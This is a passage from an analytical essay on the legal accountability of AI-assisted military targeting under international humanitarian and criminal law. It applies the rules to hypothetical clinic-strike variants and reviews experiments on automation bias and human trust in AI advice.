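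States that accept the rule may still differ over how much it requires. Many interpret "feasible" precautions as those that are practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, in Kumar's summary, requires due regard or diligence but not everything possible. Under either standard, an officer would probably have to make an easy phone call about a building, but the American standard seems to leave more room to argue that a difficult check was unnecessary.

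### When there is doubt

Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about the person's status. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Since a 2023 update, the US manual has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

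The treaty sets no percentage for how much doubt is enough. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) quotes ICRC guidance that the standard cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial and must reflect the certainty reasonably achievable in the circumstances. Even so, more than half of the names on the flagged list described earlier belong to civilians, so there is plenty of doubt about anyone on it if the officer knows nothing else about that person.

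An officer who believes the software is "99 per cent accurate" may feel no doubt. If a filter removes the report about the clinic, the officer loses a reason to doubt that the building is an ammunition store. The presumption for civilian objects may not help either, because the officer's records don't show that the building normally serves civilian purposes. The duty to verify, however, requires someone to look for reasons to doubt.

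### The reasonable commander

Lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander in the same position, with the information reasonably available at the time, could have made the same decision. They do not judge the decision by its results alone. An attack that killed patients may therefore have been lawful if the officer took every feasible precaution, and an officer who checked nothing may have broken the law even if the building was empty.

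The wording of the standard is not settled. Voss reports that experts at a meeting on proportionality did not agree on one, though every suggestion included "reasonable", "honest" or both. The choice of word matters in variant D, where the software's confidence figure is too high. The officer may have honestly believed the figure, but whether his belief was reasonable depends on what he knew about the software and what he should have asked.

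Commanders do not have to inspect targets in person. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Voss quotes, accepts that they base their decisions on information from others. But it adds that if they have even slight doubt, they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. When they evaluate the information, they must include "a serious check of its accuracy".

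### What counts as available information

"Available" could mean what was on the officer's screen, what he could feasibly have obtained, or what the armed force held anywhere. Several states addressed this in declarations when they joined the Protocol, and the WIPO treaty database reproduces them. Austria's declaration treats the information "actually available at the time of the decision" as decisive. Australia's refers to commanders' assessment of the information available to them "from all sources". Belgium's refers to relevant information that is available and that the commander could feasibly have obtained. These governments were not thinking of ranking software, and their wording does not settle whether a report 40 places down a list is available.

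The narrow reading protects officers from being judged in hindsight. Investigators know after a strike which of a million records mattered, but the officer didn't know that when deciding. Boothby insists that an inquiry judge planners on the information available to them at the time. He also holds attackers responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible before the attack. His questions for the school inquiry include which sources the planners did not consider, why they did not consider them, and whether any doubts reached the people who decided.

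If officers were judged only on what appeared on their screens, however, an army could reduce its legal duties by showing them less. The ICRC blog post argues that Article 57 sets no starting time for its duties, so commanders must gather information well before an attack and should not rely on old census figures or city maps when they can get better information. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal there likewise concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Junior commanders often lack the authority or money to do this, so the post argues that the duty can extend up the chain of command, potentially to the top.

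That suggests that what counts as "available" should depend on each person's powers. For example, information that requires connecting two databases could be available to a general who can order staff to connect them, but not to an officer with ten minutes. This interpretation is not settled law, but it fits a treaty that applies to planners as well as those who decide. The table applies the three possible meanings to the missing information in each variant.

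| Variant | On the officer's screen? | Feasible for him to obtain? | Held by the armed force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: report unread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: report ranked 40th | Only if he scrolled further | Yes, if the strike could wait five minutes | Yes |
| C: database not searched | No | Perhaps, by asking the medical service | Yes |
| D: software right 70 per cent of the time | No | Only if someone had measured it | Only if someone had measured it |

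Under any interpretation, the officer in variant A failed to take a feasible precaution. In variant B, the answer depends on why the officer had only ten minutes. If the enemy was about to move the ammunition, reading 30 items may have been all that was feasible. If headquarters wanted more strikes per day, the officer may have done all he could, but the army may not have. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

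In variant C, the strongest case is against the people who set up the software without the medical records. The army already had the report and only had to search for it. That weakens the defence they could raise, that no database of a city at war is ever current. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition force in Iraq, described this problem when he said that the urban landscape changed faster than his forces could update their imagery.

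If nobody tested the software in variant D, no part of the armed force had the 70 per cent figure, so even on the widest reading it is at fault only if it had a duty to find out. Natali Gbele argues for such a duty in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), saying that commanders must assess the reliability of the systems that filter their intelligence as well as the intelligence itself. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "objectives" and does not mention their tools, but it is hard to see how anyone could seriously check a confidence figure without knowing how often such figures are right. Even if the 95 per cent figure had been correct, it would have left a 1 in 20 chance of error, so the commentary's standard would seem to require sending a drone over the building if one could have got there in time.

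### Proportionality as a calculation

Proportionality requires comparing things with no common unit, such as the lives of a family and the loss of a radar station. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce this judgement to arithmetic. In her account, AI continues a trend that began with older tools, such as casualty models and the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value". Militaries have used this value to set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval.

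Suppose the limit is ten expected civilian deaths, and software predicts eight from each of two strikes. One would destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a crowded town, and the other a lorry full of spare tyres. A busy staff may approve both because they are under the limit, but the limit only determines who must approve a strike, and eight deaths are surely excessive for a load of tyres. The prediction also depends on which data the software uses. If the population data are a month old and families fleeing another district moved into the street last week, eight may be far too low.

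Supporters of the software can reply that the law already requires commanders to judge how much civilian harm to expect, and that a rough model is better than a guess. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* reports the argument that these systems can help commanders comply with the law by analysing more information more quickly. Dorsey accepts that some of these systems may help prevent violations. In variant C, the officer had no time to search the medical database, but a program searching it would have found the relevant information in seconds.

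Such a program would also increase what the law requires of a force, because what is feasible depends on the means the force has. An army that can search all its databases in seconds can hardly claim that searching one of them was impractical.

Much depends on how armies use the time that software saves. If a team spends ten hours checking ten targets and software does half the work, the team can use the five hours saved to check the same targets more thoroughly or to process ten more. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, with software helping to generate and prioritise them. That rate alone does not show how carefully people checked each target, because it does not account for how many people did the checking or how long they had prepared. But the ICRC notes that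 slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and pursuing speed works against it.

### Why a machine cannot make the legal decision

The ICRC holds that humans must make legal determinations, such as whether a target is lawful or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Commanders may use software to inform these determinations, but they and their superiors remain responsible for them. Relying on a single system's output is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess all available sources.

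The ICRC is particularly concerned about systems that merge several analyses into one result. People used to take part in each step, but the user of such a system may be left to decide only whether to trust it. The ICRC therefore recommends that users be able to understand and challenge an output and compare it with another source, and that they have enough time to think. The other source needs to be independent, because two programs that draw on the same outdated record will both repeat its errors.

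It is less clear how much a person must do for the decision to count as human. Blanchard and Bruun treat how far users may rely on AI as an open question, and warn that users may come to approve its proposals passively. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the systems already help to identify and nominate targets, which can limit human involvement in legally significant decisions before the final approval. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds formally satisfies the ICRC's principle, but has hardly made a legal judgement.

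### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of the law of war even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces and, if the case demands it, liable to pay compensation. Kumar notes that a failure to take feasible precautions violates the law but is not automatically a war crime, because a war crime also requires a culpable state of mind.

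This helps when knowledge is spread among several people, as in variant C. The state cannot avoid responsibility by shifting blame from the officer to the medical service or the managers, because they all work for it. Even if a private company supplied the software, the officials who accepted it work for the state.

A state may still not be responsible for a rare error that occurs after everyone has taken every feasible precaution, since Article 57 requires care rather than success. Boothby, however, writes that the school strike appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects, and considers separately whether it was a mistake. On that reading, a state might breach the ban on attacking civilian objects even if nobody was careless. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes the more cautious view that whether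 a targeting error violates the law depends heavily on the circumstances.

A state that breaks these rules owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, but victims rarely receive it. They usually cannot sue a state before an international court. Their own government might, but only if the other state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. State immunity can block claims in the courts of the victims' own country. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from claims in Italy over crimes in the Second World War. Human rights treaties may not help either. Boothby reads the main UN treaty on civil and political rights as protecting only people who are within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. That reading excludes people killed abroad by the state's missiles, but the UN Human Rights Committee reads the treaty more broadly.

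Victims also need evidence of what the attackers knew and could have checked, but the attacking state usually holds it. Even a finding against the state may achieve little. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions when they struck a mosque in Syria and killed 38 people, including five children. The United States did not find its forces at fault. When it does pay victims' families, it often does so ex gratia, without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to meet the international standard for reparation.

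## Criminal liability of officers, commanders and companies

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove both a forbidden act and the mental element the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. An officer who simply forgets to check a target breaches the duty to take precautions but has none of these states of mind.

### Intent, knowledge and mistake

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, civilian objects or hospitals. Because the crime is directing the attack, an officer can be guilty even if the attack hurts nobody. The parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury (*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Opinio Juris, 2022).

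Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba held that Article 30 does not cover someone who foresees a result only as possible and accepts it, a state of mind that lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. The standard for attacks on civilians may be higher still. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that these crimes require direct intent, meaning that the attacker aimed at civilians.

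The officer in the clinic case intentionally destroyed a building, but he did not mean to attack a clinic. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it negates the mental element, and his mistake does. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) quotes a legal commentary with almost the same example, in which an attacker does not realise that a building is a hospital. Heller concludes that an honest mistake excuses a person even if it was grossly negligent.

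Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask instead whether relying on faulty software was a *reasonable* mistake. Article 32 does not contain that word, but reasonableness still matters as evidence, because judges are unlikely to believe that an officer honestly trusted a program that had been wrong about the last five buildings.

The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used a wider standard. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. In 2003 the trial judges held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes reckless attacks but not negligent ones. A reckless attacker is not certain of hitting civilians but accepts the possibility. If the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed they were combatants. Heller accepts that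 recklessness sometimes suffices under customary law, so an officer's guilt may depend on which court tries him.

### When trusting software is reckless

| Variant | Intent and knowledge (Rome Statute) | Recklessness (Galić) |
|---|---|---|
| A: report unread on screen | No, unless he had guessed what it said | Yes, if he realised it might concern civilians and attacked anyway |
| B: report ranked 40th | No | Perhaps, if he knew that low-ranked items often mattered and the strike could wait |
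| C: database not searched | No | No, unless he knew that the medical records were missing |
| D: false confidence | No | No, if he believed the figure; perhaps, if he knew the real one |

The ICC would probably acquit the officer in all four variants, although in variant A he plainly failed to take a feasible precaution. The most likely exception is an officer who sees the heading "medical facility" and closes the report to avoid learning more, because judges might infer that he already knew.

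In variant B, he knew that he had 15 items left to read, but that is not the same as knowing about a risk to civilians. Much depends on his experience of such items. If 1 in 500 had shown that a target was civilian, the chance that at least one of the 15 would do so is about 3 per cent. If it was 1 in 20, the chance is 54 per cent, and attacking without reading them looks reckless unless there was a pressing reason not to wait. (Both figures assume that the items are independent of one another.)

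Variant D is harder to prosecute, because the false figure removes the awareness of risk that recklessness requires. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), an earlier article by Bo, makes this argument about targeting software in general. Bo thinks a standard including recklessness would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians. But she concludes that it would still fail in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because the machines change the conditions in which people perceive risks.

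Suppose that a general knows the software is right about only 70 per cent of such buildings. If the general strikes one building, he or she knows only that the strike might hit something civilian. If the general strikes ten, the chance of at least one mistake is 97 per cent, and a prosecutor could argue that the general knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. But that argument would make almost any long bombing campaign a crime, because even with software that is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 strikes is 99 per cent. Recklessness is a better standard for this case because it lets a court ask whether the risk was justified. An error rate of 30 per cent is very hard to justify if a drone could have checked each building first.

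Trust in a machine therefore tends to excuse people who had no warning that it might be unreliable and to incriminate those who did. Heller writes that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after continuing to use a weapon that he knew had behaved unpredictably before. The same should apply to a machine's advice. Unfortunately, this rewards ignorance, because an officer who never asks about the error rate is safer from prosecution than one who asks, hears that it is 30 per cent, and keeps using the machine.

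### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is the liability of superiors who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It looks like a good way to reach the people who chose the software or set the pace of work. To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove five things:

1. The commander had effective control over the forces concerned.
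2. Those forces committed a crime that the ICC can try.
3. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

Under the "should have known" standard, a military commander can be criminally liable through negligence. A civilian superior must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

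Suppose a colonel commands the officer in variant C. She controls his work, she should have known that the software did not search the medical records, and she could have ordered someone to add them. The prosecutor can prove everything required about her own conduct but still loses on the second element, because her officer made an honest mistake and so committed no crime for her to prevent or punish. Heller reaches the same result for autonomous weapons. The colonel's negligence becomes punishable only if someone below her had a guilty mind, which is unlikely if the software left the whole unit equally ignorant.

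The software cannot be the subordinate who committed the crime either. According to Heller, nearly all scholars agree that command responsibility does not apply between a human commander and a machine.

The doctrine works better when someone did commit a crime but nobody can tell who. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not name the perpetrators if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control. A commander also finds it harder to plead ignorance after a first crime, but the first clinic does not count as one if it was an honest mistake. It matters only if the unit learns what went wrong and continues as before. Its officers might then be reckless, and the colonel could be liable for their crimes under a standard like Galić. The ICC would still require proof that the officers acted with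 intent and knowledge.

### "Digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators"

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close this gap by treating decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders have to train their subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean designing and testing it properly and correcting its errors, and intervening would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people responsible, since software cannot be meaningfully punished. Commanders who should have known that a system would cause violations would be liable for negligence. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this to developers, procurement officers and operators, whom they regard as commanders in practice because each has some authority over what the system does.

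The proposal would put pressure on the people best placed to find faults. In variant D, a procurement official could no longer protect himself by not asking for test results. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and calling software a subordinate does not make its errors crimes. Software has no mental state, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, so a program that wrongly labels a clinic has not committed a war crime. Many of the proposed commanders also lack effective control, such as a programmer who wrote part of the ranking code two years before a strike and cannot call it off.

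Article 22 of the Statute is a further obstacle, because it requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the existing law without a new treaty, which is the kind of change Article 22 restricts. A national parliament would be freer to act. It could make it an offence to approve targeting software without adequate tests, and this would not require treating the software as a soldier.

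The second proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly contribute to its harmful use as accessories. It relies on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Katanga helped to supply weapons to the attackers who killed people in the village of Bogoro, but he did not carry out the killings himself. Article 25(3)(d) covers people who contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. Scharf and Bazzy would apply similar reasoning to someone who deploys software despite known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and argue this would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of them.

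The comparison is weak because the attackers at Bogoro meant to kill civilians and Katanga knew it. In the clinic case, the people running the software had no criminal purpose for anyone to assist. Scharf and Bazzy usually describe the mental element as knowing contribution, but at one point they include people who "should have known", which would turn accessory liability into liability for negligence. The idea fits better where commanders knowingly order their staff to approve a system's proposals without checking them, because those are human decisions that a court might find criminal.

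Both proposals are meant as alternatives to strict liability, under which a prosecutor need not prove any guilty state of mind. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake base their argument for strict liability on the extended form of "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal under which a person who joins a criminal plan can be guilty of further crimes that other members foreseeably commit. Scharf and Bazzy reply that the doctrine still requires foreseeability, so it is not strict liability. They add that critics have called it "guilt by association", that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it and that the Rome Statute does not include it. States would need to change the Statute, and negotiating new rules could let them weaken the old ones.

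Strict liability would give everyone involved a strong reason to test the software. But an officer who made every possible check would be convicted of the same crime as one who bombed a clinic on purpose. Some officers might reasonably refuse to use software that would have saved civilians. No-fault compensation, which requires the state to pay without convicting anyone, would avoid these problems.

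### Do machines leave a larger gap than people?

Heller doubts that accountability gaps are a good argument against autonomous weapons, because human soldiers create them too. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, or mourners at a funeral for fighters, is not guilty of a war crime. Heller thinks the debate should turn on whether machines will make such unpunishable errors more often than people do. In Heller's view, critics who assume machines will are overlooking how badly people decide when tired, frightened or overloaded.

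Heller also thinks that having many people involved could make accountability easier. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon did not know about this flaw, but the programmer who tested the weapon did. Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

Bo agrees that a gap already exists but does not think anyone should accept it as inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because each helps to cause the other. People choose and label the data, the software influences what an officer sees, and the officer approves the result. A comparison would also need statistics on human targeting errors, which are lacking.

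Everyone in a targeting process can already find a reason not to feel responsible. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe a specialist blaming the commander for an unrealistic casualty estimate while the commander thinks the information was good. AI adds more people and more possible excuses. When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so how courts would rule is uncertain. She expects them to focus more on failures of supervision and on whether the risk was foreseeable. She also worries that they will blame operators, as investigators have blamed pilots. Supervisors may be difficult to convict at the ICC because, according to Opinio Juris, a person can apparently commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a result, and the Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack do not.

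In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that whether decision-support systems help or hamper soldiers is an empirical question. If the advice is accurate, the danger may be that people wrongly ignore it. He accepts that Israel's use of AI to generate targets is concerning, but he does not return to the accountability gap.

Heller is right that a fair comparison must include human mistakes, but "more often" can refer to the error rate or the total number of errors. Suppose human staff propose 100 targets and 10 per cent are wrong, while software proposes 1,000 and 5 per cent are wrong. The software has half the error rate but produces 50 wrong targets instead of 10. If nobody is criminally responsible for any of them, the responsibility gap is half as large per proposed target with software, but five times as large in total.

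Using software to select information may also change who knows about it. A human analyst who leaves a report about a clinic out of a brief has read it, and investigators can ask her why she left it out, but if software ranks the report 40th, perhaps nobody has read it. Bo's argument is strongest here, although Heller could answer that a computer log may record exactly what happened, whereas an analyst may forget or lie.

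### Developers and suppliers

The ICC can try only individuals, so it could prosecute a supplier's engineers and executives but not the company. Some countries' courts can also try companies. Under the Rome Statute, people are liable for aiding a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a supplier whose sole aim was to make money can deny having that purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that helpers knew their help would assist a crime and that the help had a substantial effect on the crime.

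Both tests require a crime to assist, which is a problem for Heller's example of the programmer. If the officer honestly mistook the policemen for soldiers, he committed no war crime that the programmer could have aided. The Statute also covers someone who commits a crime through an innocent person. But the programmer would then need intent and knowledge, and knowing about a flaw in the software is very different from wanting policemen killed.

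Prosecutors would have a better case against executives who kept maintaining software for an army they knew was using it to attack civilians. They would need evidence of what the executives knew, perhaps from emails or the supplier's monitoring, and of how much the software contributed to the attacks. An executive might also be liable as a civilian superior for what a programmer did, but again only if the programmer had committed a crime.

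A civil claim is easier to prove than a criminal charge. In variant D, the victims' families could argue that the supplier was negligent in showing a confidence of 95 per cent without testing that figure. They would not have to prove that anyone meant to harm civilians, but they would first need a court that will hear the claim.

### Immunities in American courts

Foreign victims have often relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a U.S. law from 1789 that was long disused until lawyers began applying it to human rights cases in the 1980s (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that enabled China to identify and arrest them because of their religion. This resembles a claim against a supplier of targeting software, since both involve helping a government find people.

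The Court ruled for Cisco in June 2026. It held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law. As a result, in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's words, "there is necessarily no liability for such violations". Only three historic kinds of claim remain, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*. The Court also held, by eight votes to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not allow claims for aiding and abetting. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of abandoning two decades of precedent.

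Families could still sue under a US state's ordinary negligence or product-liability law. But military suppliers have a defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open an escape hatch. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

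In variant D, a supplier that knew the real accuracy and did not disclose it would fail the third condition. In variant C, the supplier has a good defence if the army decided which databases to search. Variant B is less clear, because the army may have asked only for a list "ranked by relevance", which is hardly a precise specification, and the ranking may change with each of the supplier's updates.

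Another defence comes from an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act that protects the government from claims over combat. Some courts had extended it to contractors who worked closely with the armed forces in wartime, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this broad protection in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A suicide bomber wounded Winston Hencely, a soldier, at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for the contractor Fluor, and Hencely alleged that the company had failed to supervise him as the army required, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The court voted six to three to let Hencely's claim proceed, holding that state law must give way only if the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own. Justice Samuel Alito objected that such suits could interfere with wartime decisions.

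In *A Bombshell for Preemption Precedent*, Bean Kinney expects the ruling to affect service contracts more than equipment contracts. Targeting software can involve both, because a supplier may sell the program and then keep staff at a headquarters to maintain it.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system, which gathered and displayed information about aircraft. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the shooting was a combat activity. In a similar suit after *Hencely*, a supplier could still argue that the military made the decision to fire. The families could answer that the military had never decided to display false information. To prove that the information was false,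 they would need the ship's records and the supplier's test results, which the government could ask the court to exclude as state secrets.

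## Experiments on AI advice, judgement and blame

Several of the moral and legal questions above depend on how people behave when software advises them. For example, a judge deciding whether an officer honestly trusted a wrong figure would want to know whether most people would have trusted it. Experiments can help because the researcher controls the advice and often knows the right answer. In the usual design, a person decides, receives advice from a machine or another person, and then decides again. The researcher counts how often people change their minds and how often they were right to do so.

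### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone warfare in which a robot gave worthless advice. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol that meant either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians and how sure they were. The robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that it would disagree with them in half of the trials, regardless of the truth.

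| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. People almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so the loss over all 12 trials was roughly half as large. Disagreement lowered accuracy this much because most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed.

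People also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot confirmed their answer, although the confirmation contained no information. In a real headquarters, an officer's confidence after consulting software may therefore be a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

The robot's appearance made little difference in the online experiment. People changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box, which is much closer to how targeting software looks.

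The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real target identification. They also made the task hard enough to leave people unsure. "Overtrust" may be a harsh word for the participants' deference to the robot, because the experimenters had introduced it as a partner that would help, and nothing in the task revealed that its advice was random. It is fairly sensible for a person who half-remembers a picture to defer to a partner who seems more certain. The officer in variant D of the clinic case, who believes a false confidence figure, could offer much the same defence.

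Having to rely on memory may also have made these participants easier to sway than the Australian cadets in Dobos and colleagues' experiment, who could still see the stranger while they decided.

### Good advice that people ignored

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Next to each statement, participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements marked 80 per cent were true, and told participants that the figures were reliable in this sense. Participants could search Google, learned the right answer after each statement and earned more money for accuracy.

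Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time if they had copied GPT-4o. There were large differences, however, depending on how sure GPT-4o was. When it put the probability at 50 per cent, following it was no better than chance, but participants got 62 per cent of those statements right. When it was fairly sure, with a probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, participants would have done better to copy it.

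Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence in people's own judgement, and hardly at all to distrust of the software. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Participants looked less carefully when GPT-4o's assessment was certain, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement than when it was undecided, but they still did not rely on the software enough to accept its answer.

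A second group of participants tried several ways of working with the software. They were right 68.9 per cent of the time without it and 72.3 per cent of the time when they saw its figures. When the software decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9 per cent if people had its help and 74.7 per cent if they did not. For this task, dividing the cases between people and software worked better than giving people advice on all of them. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best combination of people and software would do negligibly better than the software alone.

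Language models are unusually well suited to checking facts from an encyclopaedia. An army that divided up its targets in this way would also be letting software approve some of the strikes. But the experiment shows that adding a human check can make a good system worse.

The shooting down of the Iranian airliner by the *Vincennes* may be an example of "algorithm aversion", which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, treats it as one. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement. If that is right, an order to trust the system would have saved the airliner.

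### Which mistake people make

The same behaviour can show too much trust in one machine and too little in another. Suppose a person working alone is right 70 per cent of the time and gives way in 60 per cent of disagreements, equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. Suppose also that the person and the machine err independently.

| Machine working alone | Person with its advice | Best simple rule |
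|---|---:|---|
| Right 50% of the time | Right 58% of the time | Ignore it, and be right 70% of the time |
| Right 90% of the time | Right 82% of the time | Always follow it, and be right 90% of the time |

Whether an officer trusted software too much depends partly on how reliable the software was, and nobody can judge that without test results for the kind of target the officer was looking at.

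How readily people give way seems to depend a good deal on how sure they are of their own answer. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who stood by their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way. The fact-checkers had Google and felt sure of themselves, often wrongly. They remained overconfident even though they found out after every statement whether they had been right.

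An officer with ten minutes and a list of distant buildings is more like Holbrook's participants, and may not learn what was inside them for weeks, if ever. An officer watching live video, or one with long experience of a district, may be closer to the fact-checkers. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differed in many ways and neither varied these conditions one at a time.

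A machine's good record also affects how closely people watch it. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Each error by the more accurate system is more likely to pass the human check, but fewer errors can still get through in total. For example, if software is wrong in 1 case out of 100 and its users catch a fifth of the errors, 8 errors get through in 1,000 cases. If it is wrong in 10 out of 100 and they catch three fifths, 40 get through.

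### Knowledge of AI and military training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI use it better. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, completed ten rounds of an identification task. In each round, they had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

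People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not comparable with Holbrook's. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the adviser would disagree in about half of the rounds. If people changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in roughly 46 per cent of those rounds.

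After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in 20 per cent of the rounds that included advice from an algorithm. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

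There is also some evidence that people with more background in AI chose better when to change their answers, which is different from changing them less often. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the proportion of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. The researchers measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it, so something associated with it, such as an interest in puzzles, might explain the result. The figure for those with the most background also rests on few people, since three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran from 0 to 0.86.

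Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate of changes by less than two percentage points. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI. If officers react in the same way, warning them that a system is unproven may not make them much more careful.

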